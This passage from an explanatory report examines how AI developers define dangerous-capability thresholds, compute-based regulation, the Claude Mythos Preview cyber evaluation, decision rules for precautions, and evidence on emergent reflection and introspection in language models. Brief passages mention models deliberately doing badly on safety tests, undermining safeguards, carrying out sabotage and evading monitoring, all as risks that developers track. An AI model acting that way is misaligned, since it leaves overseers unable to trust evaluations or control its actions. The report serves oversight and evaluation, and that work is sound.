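5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it.

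In April 2025, OpenAI judged that three areas met all five: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Requiring a plausible path to harm excludes general unease about powerful machines. It also excludes dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which is a weakness when judging abilities that nobody designed into the system.

Requiring that a capability be measurable excludes dangers that testers cannot study. OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its main list partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Being hard to test does not make a danger smaller, so OpenAI keeps a second list, called "Research Categories", for capabilities that need more study. This list also includes the ability to deliberately do badly on safety tests and to undermine safeguards.

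The severity criterion excludes, for example, a capability whose worst use would be an attack that killed 300 people. The same capability would count under OpenAI's later companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

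A capability has to offer more than a library or search engine already did to be net new. OpenAI's definition covers cost, scale and the type of attacker as well as the outcome, so a model that let a novice do what only an expert could do before would qualify, even if its advice contained nothing new to experts.

The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that people can correct along the way. For example, doctors who relied on AI for years might lose the skill to work without it. The total harm could be large, but it would not be immediate and could be repaired.

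OpenAI treats persuasion differently in two lists of risks because the lists have different purposes, regardless of any change in the models. It removed persuasion from the main framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The companion document includes "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risk categories, though OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory.

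The five criteria all concern harm and the evidence for it, so they test only for practical significance. They don't cover how an ability arose, whether it appeared suddenly, or what happens inside the network.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

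### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. This threshold depends on how people use a model as well as what the model can do. The fourth covers the automation of research, and for now Anthropic applies it to AI research.

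Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The framework takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches the critical levels.

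The three developers worry about similar things but draw the lines in different places.

| Developer | Help with biological weapons | Automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training; for new weapons, replacing scarce experts, compared with the best AI models of 2023 | Replacing all its research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
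| Google DeepMind | Enough help for attackers with low or medium resources to add harm on a severe scale | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

The OpenAI entries are for its High threshold. One way to reach its Critical threshold for AI research is for new generations of models to arrive in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

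Anthropic's "doubling" is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year, more compute and better algorithms together are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 9. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, equivalent to multiplying training compute by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the inputs to research does not always double the resulting progress.

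Anthropic cited hacking as its reason for limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, although none of its four thresholds is specifically about hacking. A list of thresholds fixed in advance can therefore omit a capability that the developer later treats as urgent.

Reaching a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace.

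That argument is reasonable, but it means that a company that reaches the threshold, which once had to stop, now mainly has to carry out planned security work and publish its reasoning. Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in one situation, when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

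### Compute as a substitute for capability

Regulators have often used training compute instead, because developers can estimate it before a model exists and nobody has to agree on a test. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

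This was a sensible approximation when the EU drafted the law. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more compute reliably meant a more capable model. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems or giving answers that people prefer.

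On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss after the first stage of training, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

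| OpenAI model | Loss after first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points. A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This also limits Du and colleagues' earlier proposal to define emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, since reinforcement learning can apparently add abilities without changing the loss.

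These figures are about loss, so they do not by themselves show how well total compute tracks capability. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable anywhere, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there notes that, since the claim covers only "most" models, the very largest may have used more.

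California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not cover some leading models. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 probably still covers many of them, but better algorithms will make it less effective too. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, well below the EU's threshold.

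Regulators can still use compute to choose which models to examine first, but it is a poor substitute for examining them. Kaplan would measure a model's capability after all training, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are harder to measure than compute, and developers could more easily dispute the results, which is presumably why Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

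### New compared with what?

Several of these thresholds use a specific year as the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing each model with the one before it can hide a large increase in risk, though it would be easier.

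Suppose that a novice without AI has a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous weapon, and that each new model multiplies this chance by 1.25. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor, and approves any increase in risk of up to 30 per cent, will approve every model. After ten releases, the chance will be about 9.3 per cent (1 per cent × 1.25^10). If the developer instead compared each model with the original 1 per cent, it would find that the fourth had more than doubled the risk.

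A baseline fixed in the past prevents this, but it becomes harder to use over time. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so testers who want a comparison group with only the tools of 2021 have to recreate those tools. Eventually almost every new model will exceed the baseline, and the comparison will no longer help developers distinguish one release from another.

There is also a good argument for comparing a model with what is available today. If a freely available model already gives the same help, withholding a second one may prevent very little harm. Developers call the extra risk from their own model its marginal risk. But if ten companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own would make almost no difference, even though withdrawing all ten would remove the danger. Marginal risk is therefore relevant to one company's choice,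 but a government that could act on all ten models needs to know the total risk.

Both developers restrict their own use of this argument. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

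How much it matters that a model matches human experts depends on who uses it. A model as good as a leading expert offers nothing new to that expert, but it offers a great deal to someone who could never have hired one, or to anyone who wants a thousand experts working at once. Human baselines should therefore include how much the experts cost to hire and how many are available, as well as how skilled they are.

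### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying it was a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. It first gave the model to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished two abilities that had been conflated in the debate.

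An attacker needs two capabilities. The first is finding a vulnerability, for example a line of code that would let an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. The second is developing an exploit, meaning a working method of using a known vulnerability to crash the program or take control of it.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single scale and fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5, and large gaps on newer and harder benchmarks support this. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, Mythos Preview could often produce exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models could rarely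 do.

Much of the earlier disagreement arose because some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and because several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise found an improvement over earlier models, especially on multi-step simulated attacks.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an organisation that searches its code far more intensively will find more flaws even with an older model.

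Other evidence supports the same conclusion. A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

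The verdict on Mythos Preview therefore changes with the ability and the baseline.

| Compared with | Finding vulnerabilities | Developing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The trend in earlier models | Unclear, because spending rose too | About seven months ahead |
| Existing tools | Little gain for curl | Earlier models could rarely do the hardest kind |
| People | As good as elite researchers, according to Mozilla, but no new classes of flaw | Not part of the comparison |

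A fair test of the unclear part would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget, then have experts check what each reported. The checking matters because Epoch AI thinks the real advance in this area may be fewer false alarms. Suppose each report takes an expert two hours to check. A model that reports 100 real flaws and 400 false alarms would require 1,000 hours of checking, while one that reports 100 real flaws and 25 false alarms would require 250. A small team might be able to use only the second model.

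The decision to restrict the model did not require resolving the uncertainty about finding flaws. In an invented example, earlier models find usable flaws in 80 per cent of targets but exploit only 10 per cent of those flaws, so attacks succeed against 8 per cent of targets. Raising the exploit rate to 60 per cent would raise the success rate to 48 per cent, with no improvement in finding flaws. The same reasoning holds whenever exploiting flaws is the limiting step.

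The comparison with the trend also indicates how much time a restriction might give defenders. A model seven months ahead of the trend in April has the capability that the trend would reach in November. Defenders could use those months to repair software. Epoch AI expected that they would have to repair flaws much faster once such models were widely available.

### How likely is likely enough?

A decision-maker who is unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm means taking precautions against a capability the model lacks, with a loss of C. A miss means failing to take precautions against a capability it has, with a loss of L. We count the loss from a correct decision as zero.

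| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | 0 | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. Taking precautions has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Precautions are the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the rule is to act when

p > C/(C + L)

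If failing to act on a real capability is as bad as acting on one that is absent, it makes sense to act when the capability is more likely than not to be present. If failing to act is fifty times as bad, the threshold for acting drops to a probability of 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

Precautions cost money even when the danger is real, so L should be the harm they prevent minus their cost. If precautions cost 1 unit and would prevent 51 units of harm, then L is 50. The rule also assumes that precautions are fully effective. If they prevented only half of the 51 units, their expected benefit would be 25.5p, and they would be worth taking only if p were above about 4 per cent.

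Most decisions involve more than two options. Suppose a capability would cause 1,000 units of harm. Monitoring users costs 1 unit and prevents 30 per cent of the harm, while releasing the model only to trusted customers costs 50 units and prevents 90 per cent. Monitoring is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is above 1/300, or about 0.3 per cent. Restricting the release costs 49 units more than monitoring and prevents 600 more units of harm, so the extra cost is justified only above 49/600, or about 8 per cent. Cheap precautions should therefore begin at much lower probabilities than expensive ones, and a developer that uses a single threshold will adopt the cheap ones too late or the expensive ones too early.

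The inputs to the rule have to be estimated separately. Anyone who can choose L freely can justify any precaution. If the loss is a million times the harm from a false alarm, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify acting, and no test can show that a probability is lower than that. OpenAI's demand for an identifiable path to the harm helps, because critics can then dispute a specific claim. The harm from false alarms is also easy to underestimate, and it includes the benefits people go without while a useful model is held back. If regulators acted every time the probability reached 2 per cent, about 49 out of 50 alarms would be false, and people might stop taking them seriously.

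### Acting on evidence too weak to publish

When the threshold for acting is low, fairly poor evidence can justify a decision. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer has a quick test that 80 per cent of models with the capability would pass and 20 per cent of models without it would pass. If the model passes, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of 3.9 per cent. The model very probably lacks the capability, but the developer should still take precautions if missing the capability would be fifty times as bad as a false alarm.

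No scientist would announce a discovery on that evidence. Reaching a probability of 95 per cent from the same starting point would take evidence that multiplied the odds by 1,881, and this test multiplied them by only 4. Whether a network has reorganised, or understands something, is a question about what to believe, and researchers lose little by waiting for better experiments. A developer with a finished model cannot wait in the same way, because releasing the model without precautions is itself a decision.

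Reassuring results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the developer had started with a probability of 10 per cent and the model had failed the test. The probability would fall to 0.1 × 0.2 divided by (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 2.7 per cent, still above the threshold. OpenAI follows similar reasoning when it treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it cannot rule this out. It also regards the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to elicit them.

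Under the same rule, relying on a capability can require very strong evidence. A hospital might be deciding whether to let a model check prescriptions without a pharmacist. If trusting a model that cannot do the job is fifty times as bad as failing to use one that can, the hospital should rely on the model only if the probability that it can do the job is above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. A software company might reasonably guard against attackers using a model to find flaws in its software, even if the model's ability is too uncertain for the company to rely on it to find them all.

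### Who judges

The people who set a threshold may not bear the full costs of both false alarms and misses. If a company pays the full cost of a false alarm, C, but would suffer only a tenth of the loss from a miss, L, its threshold is C/(C + 0.1L). When L is fifty times C, that is 1/6, about 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for society as a whole. At any probability between these two thresholds, a company acting only in its own interest would go ahead, while the public would want it to stop. Honest and competent testing would not remove this disagreement.

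At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final judgement. Anthropic has also started sending its risk reports to outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

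Applying a threshold can take considerable judgement even when a company states it as a number, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, in both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. Under the decision rule, their leaning is no reason to wait, because people can lean against a claim and still give it a probability of 30 or 40 per cent, far more than 2 per cent.

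On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, which the policy allows because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". A rule that required an observed doubling would often take effect too late, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had read because Anthropic regarded them as useful to competitors, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind. Acting early on a forecast is sensible, but it makes independent access to the forecast more important.

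### The AGI clause

In Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, a great deal of money once depended on a judgement about capability. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 in return for rights to use its technology, but those rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built such a system.

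The parties could dispute nearly every important term in that definition: which work counts, how much of it "most" requires, and whether the humans are average workers or the best in each field. OpenAI stood to gain by announcing AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain if the announcement never came. In 2024, journalists reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Accountants could apply such a test, but it measures business success rather than capability. A company could reach that figure with a popular product of modest ability, or miss it with a highly capable one that competitors copied.

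In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the final decision away from a party with an interest in the answer. The announcement of the agreement included no test for the panel to apply, so the experts could still disagree about whether AGI requires understanding or only performance. The new terms also made less depend on the panel's verdict, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived first.

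In 2026, the companies removed the clause and tied the remaining payments to dates. This was probably wise for a contract, since everyone agrees on when a year ends. Regulators can't do the same, because a date doesn't show what a model can do, but they can avoid making their rules depend on a single word such as "AGI". Whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon more than the tools of 2021 could is hard to test, but that dispute is about evidence, whereas much of the dispute about AGI is about what the word means.

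### Moving the goalposts

People who have called an ability a sign of intelligence sometimes lose interest once a machine has it, and others then accuse them of moving the goalposts. In many cases their change of view is justified. Some researchers expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, it relied on specialised hardware and a vast search through possible moves, and could do little else. People learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, but they had no reason to doubt that Deep Blue could play chess at that level.

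Probability theory can help to identify the unfair cases. A person's confidence before a test has to equal the average of the confidence they would have after each result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(H | pass)P(pass) + P(H | fail)P(fail)

Here H is the claim at issue, for instance that a model can plan. Suppose a sceptic gives H a probability of 30 per cent, thinks the model has a 40 per cent chance of passing the test, and would drop to 20 per cent if it failed. If x is the sceptic's confidence after a pass, then 0.30 = 0.4x + 0.6 × 0.20, so x has to be 45 per cent. A sceptic who would have cited a failure as evidence against planning therefore cannot dismiss a pass as irrelevant. Similarly, an enthusiast who would have counted a pass as proof has to lose some confidence after a failure, rather than blame every failure on the prompt.

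Developers also change their criteria, and they have more to gain from doing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's removal of persuasion was a similar change. Some revisions are necessary, because a threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger that experts now understand better. But outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company revises a threshold that its models are approaching, even if the new version is an improvement.

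To revise a threshold fairly, a company would explain what was wrong with the old one and apply the new one to models it has not yet tested. For any model already being tested, it would publish the result under both. If the model crossed only the old threshold, readers could then see that the verdict had changed because of the revision, and judge whether the company's reasons for it were good enough.

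## Two claims of emergence judged step by step

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model had learned, without examples to copy, to stop and reconsider its answers. That October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models could sometimes notice when researchers altered their internal activations. Both companies called these abilities emergent, and other researchers have since tested both claims, so they are good cases for trying out the standard's six questions.

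### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base into a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text.

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question, giving its reasoning first and its final answer last.
2. A program rewards correct final answers and the required format. It does not reward any particular way of reasoning.
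3. The training method, called GRPO, gives each answer an advantage of A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where r is its reward and the other terms describe all 16 rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning also grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". In its published example, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the original equation.

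DeepSeek made two claims. The first was that reinforcement learning made the model much better at mathematics, and the second was that it produced self-reflection, which contributed to the improvement.

At least one jump in the training curves has a simple explanation. Accuracy and answer length both rose sharply at about step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. An answer cut off by the limit gets no reward, so raising the limit can improve the score immediately.

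### What the base model already did

The obvious baseline for R1-Zero is the same model before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They counted self-reflections by searching for keywords and having another language model check the results. The base model already produced a fair number, using words such as "Aha" and "wait". In one answer it wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, wrote that it was overthinking, and tried again. It probably learned this from people's writing online.

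R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning made an existing behaviour more common. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a similar finding, that self-reflection already appears at the start of training, and concludes that reflection alone cannot define an aha moment. The effect of training may also depend on the base model, since *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that base models developed in different ways under this kind of training.

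Longer answers are not clear evidence of more reflection either. GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by its length. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, each token counts for −0.001 in an answer of 1,000 tokens but only −0.0001 in one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token, so wrong answers tend to get longer. When Liu and colleagues corrected the formula, their models stopped writing ever longer wrong answers and did just as well at mathematics. Some of what DeepSeek described as extra thinking time may have been a side effect of the training formula.

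### Whether reconsidering improves the answer

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark a reconsideration. This makes reconsideration easy to count, but it does not always improve the answer. On the MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection in R1-Zero was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained several small models with GRPO and collected over a million answers at different stages of training. GPT-4o judged whether the model had changed its approach partway through each answer, and its judgements agreed well with human raters'. It found such shifts in 6.31 per cent of the answers. The main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 2.57 per cent on answers with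 a shift and 16.44 per cent on answers without one.

That comparison is misleading, because it combines three very different tasks.

| Task | Answers | Share with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

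About 83 per cent of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed its approach. The mathematics results are more informative. Accuracy was 18 percentage points lower when the model shifted, or about 8 points lower when the researchers controlled for the problem. The crossword result is unreliable because elsewhere the paper reports lower accuracy with shifts on the same number of answers.

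Even the mathematics result does not show that reconsidering does harm. A model may be more likely to reconsider when it has already made a mistake, just as people who see a doctor are on average sicker than people who don't. In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the model answer each question again with an added instruction to reconsider. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Reconsidering on request can therefore help, although some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

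These results may not apply to R1-Zero, which is hundreds of times larger than the main model in the study. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that DeepSeek released alongside R1-Zero, but report its rate of shifts as at most 0.25 per cent in one place and about 5 per cent in another.

### The verdict on R1-Zero

All this evidence comes from what the models wrote, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning reorganised R1-Zero internally. Training might have connected an internal sign of error to the decision to start again, or it might only have made certain phrases more common. *Understanding Aha Moments* examines smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot show what changed between R1-Zero and its base model.

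We therefore also don't know whether "wait" expresses anything like a recognition of error. On a selection account of content, an internal state could represent error if training preserved it because it helped the model correct mistakes. To apply this account to R1-Zero, we would need evidence that reconsidering helps it correct mistakes.

The practical case is much stronger because it rests on the gain in accuracy. Developers had good reason to adopt a method that raised a competition score by 62 percentage points without human-written solutions, regardless of why the word "wait" became more common.

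| Question | Verdict on R1-Zero | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| What is it new relative to? | Reflection was more common than in the base model, but not new | Proof that the base model used the phrases without ever changing its method |
| What is the score evidence of? | Better mathematics, but not a benefit from reflection | A fall in accuracy when researchers stop R1-Zero from reconsidering |
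| Has the inside reorganised? | Not known | A comparison of activations in R1-Zero and its base model |
| Does a structure do the work? | Not known | An internal signal that makes R1-Zero reconsider when researchers strengthen it |
| Does it represent anything? | Not known | Proof that the signal tracks real mistakes |
| What follows for decisions? | Use the training method, but don't trust an answer more because it contains "wait" | Higher accuracy in answers that R1-Zero reconsidered |

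### The concept-injection experiment

Asking a model about its thoughts reveals little, because its training text is full of people's descriptions of their own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) dealt with this by creating the internal states that the model had to report.

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The result is a vector that stands for bread.
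2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. In half of the cases, add the vector to the activations at one layer, much as in the Othello experiments, at a chosen strength. In the others, change nothing.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

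At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. In one of the odder failures, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm.

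Lindsey set four criteria for counting a report as introspective.

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the model does not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it, and does not just turn the state into words.

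The fourth criterion excludes a case that meets the other three. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" only because that word has become likely. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a harder test, because the answer "yes" has no direct connection to the injected word. Lindsey considers correct answers to this question indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and acknowledges that the experiments do not demonstrate it directly.

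### What training after the base model added

This ability is new relative to base models, unlike the reflections in R1-Zero. Lindsey found that base models often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and that no base model reported them more often when they were present. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Lindsey co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent check.

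The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one. For the finished assistant, the figures were about 39 per cent and 0 per cent. Later training therefore removed the false alarms and left the detection rate almost unchanged.

Macar and colleagues tested saved copies of another open model, OLMo, to find out which stage of training was responsible. After training on example answers, the model still gave more false alarms than correct detections. False alarms almost disappeared only after the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers. In further experiments, training on such pairs produced the ability whatever the subject of the data, and reversing the preferences prevented it.

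The evidence that the ability grows with general capability is weaker. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, performed best, but among the other models, capability predicted performance poorly. Outside researchers cannot inject concepts into Claude, so they have relied on open models. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

### What the reports are evidence of

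Injecting a concept might make a model say "yes" more often to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this confounds the test in small models but might not in larger ones. Lindsey injected concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Detection rates varied by layer, reaching 54 per cent for Qwen and 32 per cent for Llama, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials respectively. But at many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29 per cent of coherent answers that it felt as if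 it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made these absurd claims, so some of the effect remains after this control.

The models were much worse at identifying the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Injecting a concept also makes a model talk about it, which may explain many of the correct guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then find a concept by other means.

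In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters identified injected concepts better. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. With the best of 24 prompts, predictions read from a late layer carried 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of a possible log₂9 = 3.17. The predictions were almost always right when the concept was "programming", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this does not clearly show whether the model recognised the concept or was merely pushed towards it.

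Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the prompt. By default, the probability of a "yes" after an injection was 0.3 per cent. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised this to 39.9 per cent, while the rate without an injection rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. In a larger Llama model, the same document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. A single detection rate is therefore of little use for judging a model unless the prompt is also known.

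The most serious objection is that the models may be detecting anything strange, not injected thoughts in particular. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, while its activations were left alone. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too, perhaps because the test offered no better answer. But when the researchers added the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, Llama 3.1 70B still performed close to chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

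In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test that a model cannot pass just by tending to say "yes". They injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none".

| Model | Correct position (chance is 10%) | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
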